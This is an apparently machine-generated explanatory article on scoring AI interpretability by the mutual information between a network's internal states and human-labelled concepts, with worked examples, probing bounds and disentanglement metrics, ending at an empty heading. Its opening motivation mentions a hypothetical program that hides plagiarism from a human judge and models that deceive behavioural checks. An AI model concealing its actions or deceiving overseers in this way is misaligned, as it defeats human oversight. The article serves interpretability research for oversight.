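# Mutual information between an agent's internal state and human concepts as a measure of interpretability

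## Internal states, human concepts and mutual information

Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside an AI system. Most current systems are neural networks. Engineers choose the training procedure, training sets the network's parameters, and the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer come without labels. One proposal scores a network's interpretability by the mutual information between these numbers and some property of the world that people have a word for. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is how many bits of information the internal numbers carry about the property.

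Whoever is responsible for an AI system (the overseer) can usually copy out every number in it at any moment, but doesn't know what the numbers stand for. Watching the system's behaviour doesn't always reveal a problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined a program that writes novels and plagiarises some of them, with enough rewording to defeat a text search. A human judge could be much cleverer than the program and still miss the plagiarism, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. One remedy they reviewed was to let the overseer evaluate a system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. They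 add that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that deceives. Looking inside may also give earlier warning, since an agent has to hold the information it acts on before it acts. But an overseer who looks inside needs some idea of how much there is to read, preferably as a number, which the proposed measure is meant to provide.

### Setting up the two variables

An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions or outputs, such as a chess program or a language model. Its internal state, Z, is the set of numbers inside it at a given moment, for example the activations of one layer or the contents of a memory that carries over from step to step. A feature or concept, F, is a property of the situation that people can name and label, such as "the door is open" or "my king is in check". The labels come from a person or, in a simulated world, from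 the simulator.

The feature f and the internal state z are random variables because the situation is chosen at random. Neither has to be random once the situation is fixed. On a particular chessboard the king is either in check or not, and a deterministic network computes the same numbers every time it receives that position. Drawing many positions at random from a large collection, running the agent on each, and recording both the feature's value and the internal state gives an estimate of the joint distribution p(f, z). Mutual information is a property of this distribution, so a different collection of positions can give a different value for the same network.

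Entropy is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks inside:

H(F) = − Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a fact that always holds has zero. If a piece is equally likely to be on any of a chessboard's 64 squares, its location has six bits of entropy.

Now let the overseer see the internal state. Each state z leaves a revised distribution over the feature, p(f|z), and this distribution has an entropy of its own. Conditional entropy is the average of these leftover entropies, with each state weighted by how often it occurs:

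H(F|Z) = − Σ p(f, z) log₂ p(f|z)

(For continuous states an integral replaces the sum over z.) Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(F;Z) = H(F) − H(F|Z)

The mutual information between the agent's internal state and a feature is the average number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. A single unusual state can leave the overseer less sure about the feature than before, but observing the state never increases uncertainty on average.

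### A door and a unit

Suppose a robot works in a building where one door is open half the time. A binary unit in the robot's network is on 90% of the time when the door is open and off 90% of the time when it is shut.

Before looking, the overseer faces a fair coin: H(F) = 1 bit. If the unit is on, the door is open with probability 0.9. If the unit is off, the door is shut with probability 0.9. Either way the remaining uncertainty is that of a coin which lands on one side 10% of the time. Write h(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the entropy of a biased coin. Then h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47, and

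I(F;Z) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

*Mutual Information*, an online textbook chapter, includes this calculation as an exercise about a noisy line that flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability.

A unit that is right 90% of the time removes only about half the uncertainty about the concept, or 0.53 bits. At 75% agreement the figure is 0.19 bits, and even at 99% it is 0.92. A unit that is wrong 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because an overseer who knows this can invert its output.

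The score also depends on how often the door is open. If the door is open only 1% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.08 bits, which is the maximum score for any unit. The same unit, still with a 10% error rate, then scores about 0.025 bits. A low score can therefore mean that a feature is rare rather than that the agent fails to track it. This is a problem for oversight because the situations that worry an overseer most are often rare.

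### Properties that matter later

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the feature and the state are statistically independent. An equivalent formula shows why:

I(F;Z) = Σ p(f, z) log₂ [ p(f, z) / (p(f) p(z)) ]

If F and Z are independent, p(f, z) equals p(f) p(z) everywhere, so every ratio is one and every logarithm is zero. Any kind of dependence makes the sum positive. Mutual information is symmetric in F and Z and, according to the course notes *Average mutual information*, cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. One on/off unit can carry at most one bit, so it cannot encode the six-bit location of a chess piece.

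The data-processing inequality is the property that does the most work. If g is any computation that starts from Z alone, then

I(F;Z) ≥ I(F;g(Z)).

Processing the state cannot add information about the feature. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) connects this with the adage "garbage in, garbage out". Suppose a second unit in the robot copies the first but makes independent errors 10% of the time. The second unit agrees with the door when both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and its information about the door drops to 0.32 bits. Later units in the chain cannot recover the lost information unless they have another source of evidence about the door.

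The inequality means that the internal state cannot carry more information about the door than the robot's observations and memory did. It also limits designs that route a network's decisions through human concepts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the argument in its simplest form. If a model computes its concepts C from a representation Z, the concepts hold no more information about the prediction target Y than Z does, I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;Z). If Z holds information about Y that the concepts miss, a model confined to the concepts has strictly less information for predicting Y.

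The same inequality implies that invertible re-coding leaves the mutual information unchanged. Reversibly rotating, rescaling or reordering a layer's activations cannot add information about F, and neither can undoing the change, so the old and new states carry exactly the same amount. This helps when comparing networks that arrange their activations differently, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how easy the activations are to read, since a layer scores the same after any scrambling that can be undone.

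### Armstrong's definition

*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, clearly states the idea of using mutual information to decide what an agent's internal variables stand for. Armstrong was addressing the older puzzle of how the symbols inside a system come to be about anything, rather than trying to score neural networks. Stevan Harnad had named this puzzle in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), and warned that almost anything can be described as following a rule it doesn't contain. For example, an observer can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", even though that rule appears nowhere in the thermostat.

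Armstrong's answer, which he called "derisively simple", uses prediction instead of interpretation. In the notation used here, an internal variable Z is a symbol for a feature F in a set of environments E if and only if knowing Z lets one predict F well within E. He suggested that high mutual information between Z and F, or low conditional entropy H(F|Z), could measure this.

Those two tests can disagree, as they do for the rare door. If the door is open 1% of the time, H(F|Z) is at most 0.08 bits for any unit, even one that flickers at random, so a test for low conditional entropy would accept the flickering unit as a symbol for the door. Mutual information is the safer of Armstrong's two suggestions because it measures how much observing the unit reduces uncertainty about the door, which is zero for the flickering unit.

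Pimentel and colleagues arrived at the same quantity separately, in research on language models. They argued that probing, or training a second model to predict a linguistic property from a network's internal state, amounts to estimating mutual information.

One reader of Armstrong's post objected that it assumes a ready-made ontology, and another that treating variables as the basic unit already assumes the gap between symbol and meaning has been bridged. Armstrong himself had said that the post took the internal variables as given, and he later described cases where the criterion gives the wrong answer. These objections seem fair as criticism of a theory of meaning, but they matter less for the overseer's use of the idea, because the overseer already has a list of human concepts and a particular layer to examine, and wants to know how the two are related. However, the measure then covers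 only the concepts on the list.

### Why the environments belong to the definition

Armstrong gave most of his attention to the set E. His example was the thermostat, which philosophers have often discussed since the computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle disagreed over whether it has beliefs about temperature. On Armstrong's reading, Searle's case against the thermostat amounts to the empirical fact that its internal variable predicts temperature badly once conditions vary.

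In a laboratory, the current that reaches the thermostat from its thermometer follows the room's temperature almost perfectly, so "measuring temperature" and "measuring current" describe the device equally well. In everyday environments, someone might leave the thermometer in the sun, which makes the reading too high, or swap the wire for another, which breaks the connection between the reading and the room. A person in charge of the thermometer would move it into the shade, but the thermostat's internal variable still tracks the current in both cases. Across everyday environments, this variable therefore has more information about current than about temperature, and Armstrong concludes that "measuring current" is the better description.

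Armstrong soon decided that temperature was a poor illustration because people judge it unreliably, and turned to burglary in *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019). An alarm on a greenhouse door goes off when the opening door breaks a circuit. It tracks the circuit rather than intruders, so it misses a burglar who climbs in through a window and goes off when the wind blows the door open. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, though a bear could trigger it and a burglar could spray the lens. A human guard is even harder to fool. The situations each detector handles overlap, but a more capable detector does not always handle everything a simpler one does. For example, a burglar who sprays the camera and then walks in through the door evades the camera but sets off the door alarm. No computable agent tracks the intruder in every conceivable environment,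 so requiring high mutual information across *all* environments would disqualify every such agent.

The same thing happens to trained networks when two features always occur together. Armstrong describes a classifier trained only on images of black cats and white dogs. On those images, its output carries exactly as many bits about colour as about species, and the question of which one it "really" represents has no answer until somebody shows it a white cat. Taylor and colleagues describe a case from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, where his group had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier sorted the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. On those slides, the mutual information between the classifier's output and the kind of bug would have been high.

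Pooling environments can lower the measured mutual information. Suppose half the robot's situations come from the original building, where the unit agrees with the door 90% of the time, and half from a second building, where it agrees only 50% of the time. Overall agreement is 70%, which gives 0.12 bits, while the average of the two buildings' separate scores, 0.53 and zero, is about 0.27. The difference is the information the overseer loses by not knowing which building the robot is in. "0.53 bits about the door" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

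### What recommends the measure

Mutual information is appealing partly because it puts very different features on one scale. It measures information about a door, a king in check or the position of a chess piece in the same unit, bits. Accuracy scores are harder to compare, because 90% on a yes/no question is a very different achievement from 90% on a choice among 64 squares.

The definition also assumes nothing about how the agent works. It needs only the joint distribution of F and Z, so it applies equally to a language model, a recurrent network and a thermostat. *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool for finding neurons that correspond to human concepts, relies on this. It treats the network's structure as irrelevant and computes the mutual information between each neuron's activations and yes/no concept labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because a finite sample can make unrelated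 variables look slightly dependent, it also compares each score with the scores expected by chance, which it estimates by permuting the data.

A further advantage of mutual information over ordinary correlation is that it captures nonlinear dependence. For example, a unit might be 0 when a door is shut and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is open. The unit's correlation with the door is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. If the door is open half the time, their mutual information is one bit, because the unit's value always shows whether the door is open.

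*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), which studies networks that predict partly through named concepts and partly through an unlabelled extra channel, argues that measures like mutual information are less intuitive for people than scores based on accuracy. "Right 90% of the time" needs no explanation, while "0.53 bits" took several paragraphs to explain. But accuracy is easy to misread. If the door is shut 90% of the time, a unit stuck on "shut" is also right 90% of the time, even though it carries zero bits of information about the door. An overseer would benefit from seeing both numbers, along with how often the door is open.

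## Which mutual information: single units, whole states and sets of concepts

The robot example had one unit and one door. A real network has thousands of units, and an overseer usually has a list of concepts, so "the mutual information between state and concepts" can mean several different quantities. Write the state as Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ), with one number per unit, and the list as F₁, …, F_K. An overseer could measure:

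- I(F;Zᵢ), the information that one unit carries about one concept
- I(F;Z), the information that the whole state carries about one concept
- I(F₁, …, F_K; Z), the information that the whole state carries about the whole list

The whole state carries at least as much information about a concept as any single unit, because each unit is part of the state. The state also carries at least as much information about the whole list of concepts as about any one concept on it. However, a single-unit score can be zero while the whole-state score is at its maximum.

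### Units that are informative only together

A staircase light often has a switch on each floor, and flipping either one changes the light. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up, each switch is up half the time independently of the other, and the robot has one unit for each switch. The light is then the "exclusive-or" of two fair bits. An overseer who sees that the first switch is up still gives the light a 50% chance of being on, because that depends on the second switch. Therefore

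I(F;Z₁) = 0, I(F;Z₂) = 0, and I(F;Z₁,Z₂) = 1 bit.

*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares this kind of arrangement to an encrypted message and its key. An overseer who checks units one at a time would find no information about the light, even though the two units together determine it completely.

Copying causes the opposite problem. If two units both copy the door's state perfectly, each carries one bit about it, and adding their scores gives two bits, even though the door's state has only one bit of entropy. Each further copy adds another bit to the total.

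Comparing the sum with the joint score may not reveal which problem is present. For two units, the joint score minus the sum equals synergy (information available only from both units together) minus redundancy (information available from either), and the two can cancel. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, construct a case where they do. The last row of this table is their case, translated into doors and lights. In the last two rows, the concept is the state of the door and the light together, which has two bits of entropy.

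| What the units record | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the door | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each records one of the light's two switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 copies the door, unit 2 copies the light | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both copy the door, and each also records one switch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows have identical scores, but the networks are quite different. In the last row, losing either unit destroys all information about the light but none about the door.

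Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the joint information into four parts: what only the first unit provides, what only the second provides, redundancy and synergy. The three mutual informations in each row of the table give three equations for these four unknowns, so the method also needs a definition of redundancy. For each value of the concept, Williams and Beer take the amount of information each unit provides about it, keep the smaller amount, and average the results. Griffith and Koch object that this rule compares how much information the units provide but ignores whether it is the same information. When one unit copies the door and the other copies the light, the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the units share no information.

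Researchers have since proposed many other definitions. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), some of the properties researchers wanted in a definition are incompatible with each other, so no definition is best for every purpose. The number of parts also grows from 7,579 with five units to over 7.8 million with six.

Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this explosion by building networks with layers only five units wide. They calculated how many units, on average, an observer must read at once to get a piece of information about the correct label. A value of 1 means that all of this information can be read from single units. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the value fell during training and from each layer to the next. In the last layers of a network that classifies photographs, it ended close to 1, so checking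 one unit at a time would have worked fairly well there. But these experiments measured information about the label that the networks were trained to output, in small layers near the output. Information about a concept that a network wasn't trained to output may be spread across many more units.

There is some evidence that information is spread across units in language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. As Riedl and Rosas summarise the results, synergy dominates in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones, while untrained networks lack this pattern. However, the paper measured the information that heads carry about their own later activity, not about human concepts. It also defined redundancy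 as the smaller of two mutual informations, which has the same flaw that Griffith and Koch identified. The results give reason to suspect that single-unit searches miss concepts in language models, but they don't show how many.

Measuring the whole state avoids these problems but may not distinguish one layer from another. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a deterministic network with continuous activations almost always gives different inputs different activations. If the input determines the label, every layer of such a network therefore carries the full H(F) bits about the label.

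### Readability and coverage

Raw bits are awkward for comparing concepts because a concept's entropy limits its score. The usual remedy is to divide by that entropy. Call the result readability:

readability = I(F;Z) / H(F)

Readability is the fraction of the uncertainty about a concept that the state removes, and it runs from 0 to 1 for a concept with discrete values. Using a fraction partly corrects for how rare a concept is. When the robot's door is open 1% of the time instead of half the time, the door unit's score in bits falls more than twentyfold, but its readability falls only from 53% to about 31%. Readability is undefined for a concept that never varies in the test data, because H(F) is then zero.

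Dividing by the entropy of the state instead gives the fraction of the state that the concept accounts for:

coverage = I(F;Z) / H(Z)

Suppose the robot has 1,000 binary units that behave like independent fair coins, and one of them copies the door. The state has 1,000 bits of entropy, so the door's readability is 100% but its coverage is only 0.1%. An overseer's fifty yes/no concepts, even if all were perfectly readable, could account for at most fifty bits, or 5% of the state. Coverage can also be high when readability is low. If a chess program has a single unit that records whether a knight is on a light or a dark square, and all 64 squares are equally likely, the knight's location covers 100% of that one-bit state. But the unit provides only one of the location's six bits, so the location's readability is 17%.

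High readability means that the state contains the answers to the overseer's questions. The remaining 999 bits might be noise, useful facts missing from the list, or a plan the overseer would want to know about. Neither readability nor coverage shows which, but low coverage limits how much of the state the overseer can claim to have understood.

Coverage in this form works only for discrete states, because the entropy of a continuous activation grows without limit as the measurement becomes finer. Once the bins used to record activations are narrow enough, halving their width adds about one bit of entropy per unit, while the information about a yes/no concept never exceeds one bit. Coverage therefore tends to zero for every finite list of concepts. Differential entropy, Shannon's formula for continuous variables, doesn't solve this, because it can be negative and because doubling an activation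 adds one bit without changing what the network represents. Computers store activations with finite precision, which makes the entropy finite, but counting every possible value would give the last decimal place as much weight as any other digit.

Any definition for continuous states therefore has to specify which differences matter. Ehrlich and colleagues restricted each unit to four or eight levels during both training and analysis, which makes H(Z) finite and makes limited precision part of the network. Other researchers add noise to the activations so that very small differences disappear. Another approach is to test how much of a state can be reconstructed from a description in words.

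### Saliency and selectivity

Two papers from 2026 return to single units. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to only one concept. In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. They studied TabPFN 2.0.9, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, on hospital emergency records. The model predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission to hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases, ranging from broad categories such as "signs and symptoms" to specific conditions such as cardiogenic shock.

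Their saliency score depends on a neuron's rank. For neuron i and concept j, let p be the fraction of all neurons that carry at least as much information about the concept as neuron i does. Then

saliency(i, j) = − log p

Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept:

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ_c saliency(i, c)

To check whether high scores could arise by chance, Knauer and Rodner worked out how these scores would be distributed if no neuron favoured any concept. With C concepts, the probability that a neuron's selectivity for a given concept reaches s is (1 − s)^(C−1). The probability of reaching 0.5 is therefore one half with two concepts, but about one in eight million with 24. They then corrected for the number of neuron-concept pairs. For 2,304 neurons and 24 concepts, the correction multiplies this probability by about 110,000, giving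 roughly 0.013.

Saliency is hard to interpret because it is based on ranks, and some neuron has to rank first for every concept even if no neuron carries more than a trace of information about it. Even a neuron that ranks first cannot pass the corrected test on saliency alone, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

Knauer and Rodner tested the most salient and selective pair for each task, and two of the four passed. One involved a neuron in the network predicting transfer to intensive care, with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations, and the other a neuron in the network predicting admission, with a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Most neurons were neither salient nor selective. They conclude that interpretable neurons can emerge without special training and that a simple search can sometimes find them, but they found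 no grandmother cells. They also note that their test treats neurons and concepts as independent, although diagnostic codes form a hierarchy and layers feed into each other.

*ConceptTracer*, by the same two researchers and a colleague, redefines saliency as the normalised mutual information itself, so a neuron has to carry substantial information to score well. It also changes the permutation test to move each patient's codes as a block, which preserves the relationships between codes while breaking their link to the neurons. The researchers used a newer version of the model, TabPFN 6.3.2, with 192 neurons in each of 24 layers. They dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases, leaving 354 specific, 282 intermediate and 24 broad ones. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

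The best pairs now involved conditions such as obesity, heart failure and depressive episodes. Congenital malformations and transport accidents were no longer among them, even though the hospital records and the four tasks were the same. The model version, the training samples and the definition of saliency had all changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. The paper presents the results as evidence that the tool helps people discover interpretable neurons, which seems right for the few that passed. But neither study measured how much information a whole layer carries about these codes, so the low count could mean that TabPFN mostly lacks these concepts or that it spreads them over many neurons.

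### The mutual information gap

A similar score comes from earlier research on "disentangled" representations, in which each unit captures one factor of variation, such as the size or position of a shape in an image. Much of this work used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap. For each concept, find the unit with the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the concept's entropy. Averaging over K concepts gives

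gap = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(Fₖ; Z_best) − I(Fₖ; Z_second) ] / H(Fₖ)

where the best and second-best units can differ from concept to concept. The gap runs from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the gap between the top two units instead of averaging the best scores. First, two units might each mix size and position, so that both are fairly informative about both factors. The best scores could then be fairly high, but the gap would be small. Second, they wanted compact representations, in which no unit repeats information that another provides. In the robot, the door unit carries 0.53 bits and its noisy copy 0.32, so the gap for the door is 0.21. If both units copied the door's state perfectly, the gap would be zero even though the door would be 100% readable. Penalizing copies is reasonable when the goal is one unit per concept, but a spare copy does no harm to an overseer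 who only wants to read the door.

The gap compares different units for the same concept, whereas selectivity compares different concepts for the same unit. If one unit stores every factor and the others store nothing, the difference between the top two units is at its maximum for every factor, so the gap is 1 even though nothing is disentangled. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem with simple data and excludes such cases from its experiments. Selectivity would reveal the problem, since a unit equally salient for ten concepts scores only 0.1 for each.

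The gap also misses information spread across more than two units. In *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, Tokui and Sato (2021) took a representation with five factors, each stored in its own unit, and added a second set of units containing mixtures of all five. Even when the added units carried the mixtures almost without noise, the gap fell by only about a tenth, because no single added unit held much information about any one factor. Their alternative score, UniBound, which subtracts the information in all the other units together, fell to zero. The two scores also differed on trained networks. On images of simple shapes, the training method FactorVAE had a higher gap than another method, β-VAE, but a low UniBound score, because it stored the same factor redundantly across several units.

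Published gap scores are often not comparable, because researchers calculate them differently. Chen and colleagues used the noisy values that the autoencoder samples for each unit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the average value before the noise, sorted into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) calculates both versions and finds lower scores with the noise included. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) keeps the name but divides by the total mutual information across the units instead of by H(F). If one unit carries 0.02 bits about a fair yes/no concept and no other unit carries any, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.02, while dividing by the total gives 1, the maximum score.

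### The concept list and the test data

Adding a concept to the list can never reduce coverage, the information the state carries about the whole list, and can never increase a unit's selectivity for the concepts already listed. Suppose a unit copies whether the door is open and has no information about anything else on the list. Its selectivity for "the door is open" is 1. If the overseer adds "the doorway is clear", which is true in exactly the same situations, the selectivity falls to 0.5, although nothing in the robot has changed. The *ConceptTracer* results show the same effect, with markedly higher selectivity for the 24 broad codes than for the hundreds of narrower ones.

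A missing concept can also hide information entirely. Suppose two doors are each open half the time, independently of each other, and a unit is on when exactly one of them is open. The unit carries zero bits about either door alone, but one bit about the two doors jointly and one bit about the concept "the doors are in different positions". An overseer who scores the doors one at a time would dismiss the unit as uninformative.

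The scores depend just as much on the test data. Suppose the robot has one unit that copies the door and another that copies a lamp. If the test situations include every combination of door and lamp equally often, each unit has a selectivity of 1 and the gap is 1. If instead the lamp is on exactly when the door is open in every test situation, both units carry one bit about the door and one bit about the lamp, so the selectivities fall to 0.5 and the gap to zero. Chen and colleagues found that disentanglement was less likely when they trained networks on images of faces in which some poses were up to four times as common as others. Uneven data may well make it harder for a network to separate factors, but if the scores were computed on the same uneven data, the calculation itself could account for some of the drop.

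Coverage also depends on the amount of test data. The state of a deterministic network tested on N equally frequent situations has at most log₂ N bits of entropy, and it reaches that limit when every situation produces a different state. In that case, a perfectly readable one-bit concept covers 10% of the state when measured on 1,024 chess positions, but only 5% in the same network when measured on about a million.

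## Estimating the quantity from below with a trained probe

Computing the scores so far requires the overseer to know the joint distribution p(f, z). The overseer nearly knows it for the robot's door unit, because door and unit have only four combinations and a few thousand observations show how often each occurs. A layer in a real network has thousands of units. Even 1,000 binary units would have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and with continuous activations an overseer will almost never see the same state twice.

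Counting overestimates the mutual information when every state in the sample is different. Each state then appears with exactly one value of the feature, so the estimated conditional entropy is zero and the estimated mutual information is the full H(F). The estimate would still be at its maximum if the overseer replaced the labels with coin flips unrelated to the state. Sorting activations into bins helps with one unit at a time, but with ten bins per unit, six units already have a million combinations.

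The overseer does not know p(f|z), the true probability of each feature value given the state. *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003) proposed replacing it with a model, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

### The Barber–Agakov bound

Write E[·] for an average over situations, so that the conditional entropy is

H(F|Z) = − E[log₂ p(F|Z)]

Let q(f|z) be a probe, here any model that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each value of the feature. Using q where the formula has p gives the probe's cross-entropy, the average surprise, in bits, of someone who relies on the probe's probabilities:

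cross-entropy = − E[log₂ q(F|Z)]

Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy in two:

− E[log₂ q(F|Z)] = − E[log₂ p(F|Z)] + E[log₂ ( p(F|Z) / q(F|Z) )]

The first term on the right is H(F|Z). The other is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. For two distributions p and q over the same values, this divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(f) log₂ [ p(f) / q(f) ]

D(p‖q) is the extra surprise from relying on q when the truth is p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It can't be negative because ln x is never more than x − 1. This makes −D(p‖q) at most Σ p(f) [q(f)/p(f) − 1] / ln 2, and that sum is at most zero because probabilities add up to one.

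Subtracting both sides from H(F) and rearranging gives

I(F;Z) = H(F) + E[log₂ q(F|Z)] + E[D( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) )]

Nobody can compute the last term, since it contains the unknown p, but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves the Barber–Agakov bound:

I(F;Z) ≥ H(F) + E[log₂ q(F|Z)]

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence from p to q, which is zero only when the probe's probabilities are correct for every state that occurs. The bound is called "variational" because one varies q to raise it. Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss for classifiers, so training an ordinary classifier on the internal state maximises the bound.

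Barber and Agakov used the bound to design noisy channels that transmit as much information as possible, so they adjusted the encoder and the decoder in turn. In one example, they encoded images of handwritten 1s and 8s in seven binary units and reconstructed the images from those units. In a probing study, the agent is the encoder and stays fixed, and only the decoder is trained. Barber and Agakov remarked that the bound seemed to have attracted little attention as a practical tool, but its use has since become routine. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses it to select the parts of an input that best account for a model's prediction, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves it again in an appendix.

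The probe gives only a lower bound, so a high value shows that the state contains the information, but a low value could mean either that the state lacks it or that the probe is poor. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) pairs this bound with an upper bound, but computing the upper bound requires the probability density of the state given the feature, which an overseer doesn't have for a trained network. The only upper bound available without extra work is the feature's entropy, H(F).

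### Probes for the door unit

The robot's original unit, which is right 90% of the time about a door that is open half the time, carries 0.53 bits. Suppose a probe reads the unit and assigns a probability of 80% to whatever the unit indicates. Its cross-entropy is

− 0.9 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.52 bits

so the bound is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 bits. The divergence between the true 90/10 distribution and the probe's 80/20 is 0.05 bits, which is the difference between 0.53 and 0.48.

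Being too confident is more costly than being too cautious:

| Probability the probe assigns to the unit's reading | Cross-entropy | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 99.99% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.86 |

All five probes make the same guesses, with 90% accuracy. A negative lower bound is still valid but useless, because mutual information is never negative. Barber and Agakov also got some negative bounds and left them out of a plot for clarity.

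### The procedure

1. Choose an environment, run the agent on situations drawn from it, and record the feature's value and the internal state each time. Leave the agent's own parameters alone.
2. Split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. Keep situations from one episode or one game in the same set, since neighbouring situations are often near-duplicates.
3. Train several probes on the training set to minimise cross-entropy, and pick the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set.
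4. Run that probe once on the test set and average − log₂ q(f|z). This is the held-out cross-entropy.
5. Estimate H(F) from the frequency of each feature value in the same environment.
6. Subtract the held-out cross-entropy from H(F).
7. Calculate an interval for the result, from the spread of the individual test losses or by resampling the test set. If the situations come in episodes, resample whole episodes.

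Pimentel and colleagues used a similar method to measure grammatical information in the language model BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the best validation score and reported its cross-entropy on the test set. They argued for using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a more accurate probe gives a tighter lower bound.

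The interval in the last step expresses uncertainty about the lower bound and leaves out the gap between that bound and the true mutual information, so only its lower end constrains the mutual information. Suppose the overseer tests the 80% probe on 1,000 situations and knows that the door is open half the time. The loss is 0.32 bits when the unit is right and 2.32 when it is wrong, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 bits and a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.52. The true mutual information, 0.53, is above this interval.

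For a continuous feature, such as a score or a distance, H(F) is often unknown. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the bound can't then serve as an absolute estimate, but can still be used to compare how much information two states carry about the same feature, because H(F) cancels. The gaps between the bounds and the true values cancel only if the probes fit both states equally well.

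### How the guarantee fails

The inequality holds for an exact average over situations and a probe chosen without looking at them. A test set of new situations approximates these conditions. On the training set, a large enough probe can memorise a coin-flip label for every state, which brings its cross-entropy close to zero. The overseer would then report nearly a full bit of information when the state contains none about the label. Duplicates that land in both sets cause a smaller overestimate, as does choosing among probes by their test scores. With 50 equally good probes and the 1,000 door situations above, reporting the best test score would add about 0.04 bits by luck if the probes' errors were independent.

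Overfitting is less harmful if the test data are clean. An overfitted probe assigns high probability to wrong labels for new states, so its held-out cross-entropy rises and the bound drops. The bound remains valid, but comparisons between states become less reliable. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's internal states with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In principle a BERT state identifies the word, so it carries at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fixed vector. For Turkish, however, the measured cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so BERT's bound was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues explain that these probes are hard to fit with limited data. An overseer who treated the bounds as the mutual information itself would have wrongly ranked fastText above BERT.

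Any error in H(F) changes the estimate by the same amount. Entropy calculated from observed frequencies tends to be too low in small samples, which is the safe direction for a lower bound. Taking H(F) from one environment and the cross-entropy from another is a worse error. Researchers often balance their data so that a rare feature is present in half the examples, which raises its entropy to one bit. Suppose the robot's door is open 1% of the time, and a probe ignores the state and always assigns a probability of 1% to "open". Its cross-entropy on ordinary situations is 0.08 bits. Subtracting this from the one bit of the balanced data would give an estimate that the state carries 0.92 bits about the door, even though the probe never used the state.

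### Two reasons for a low cross-entropy

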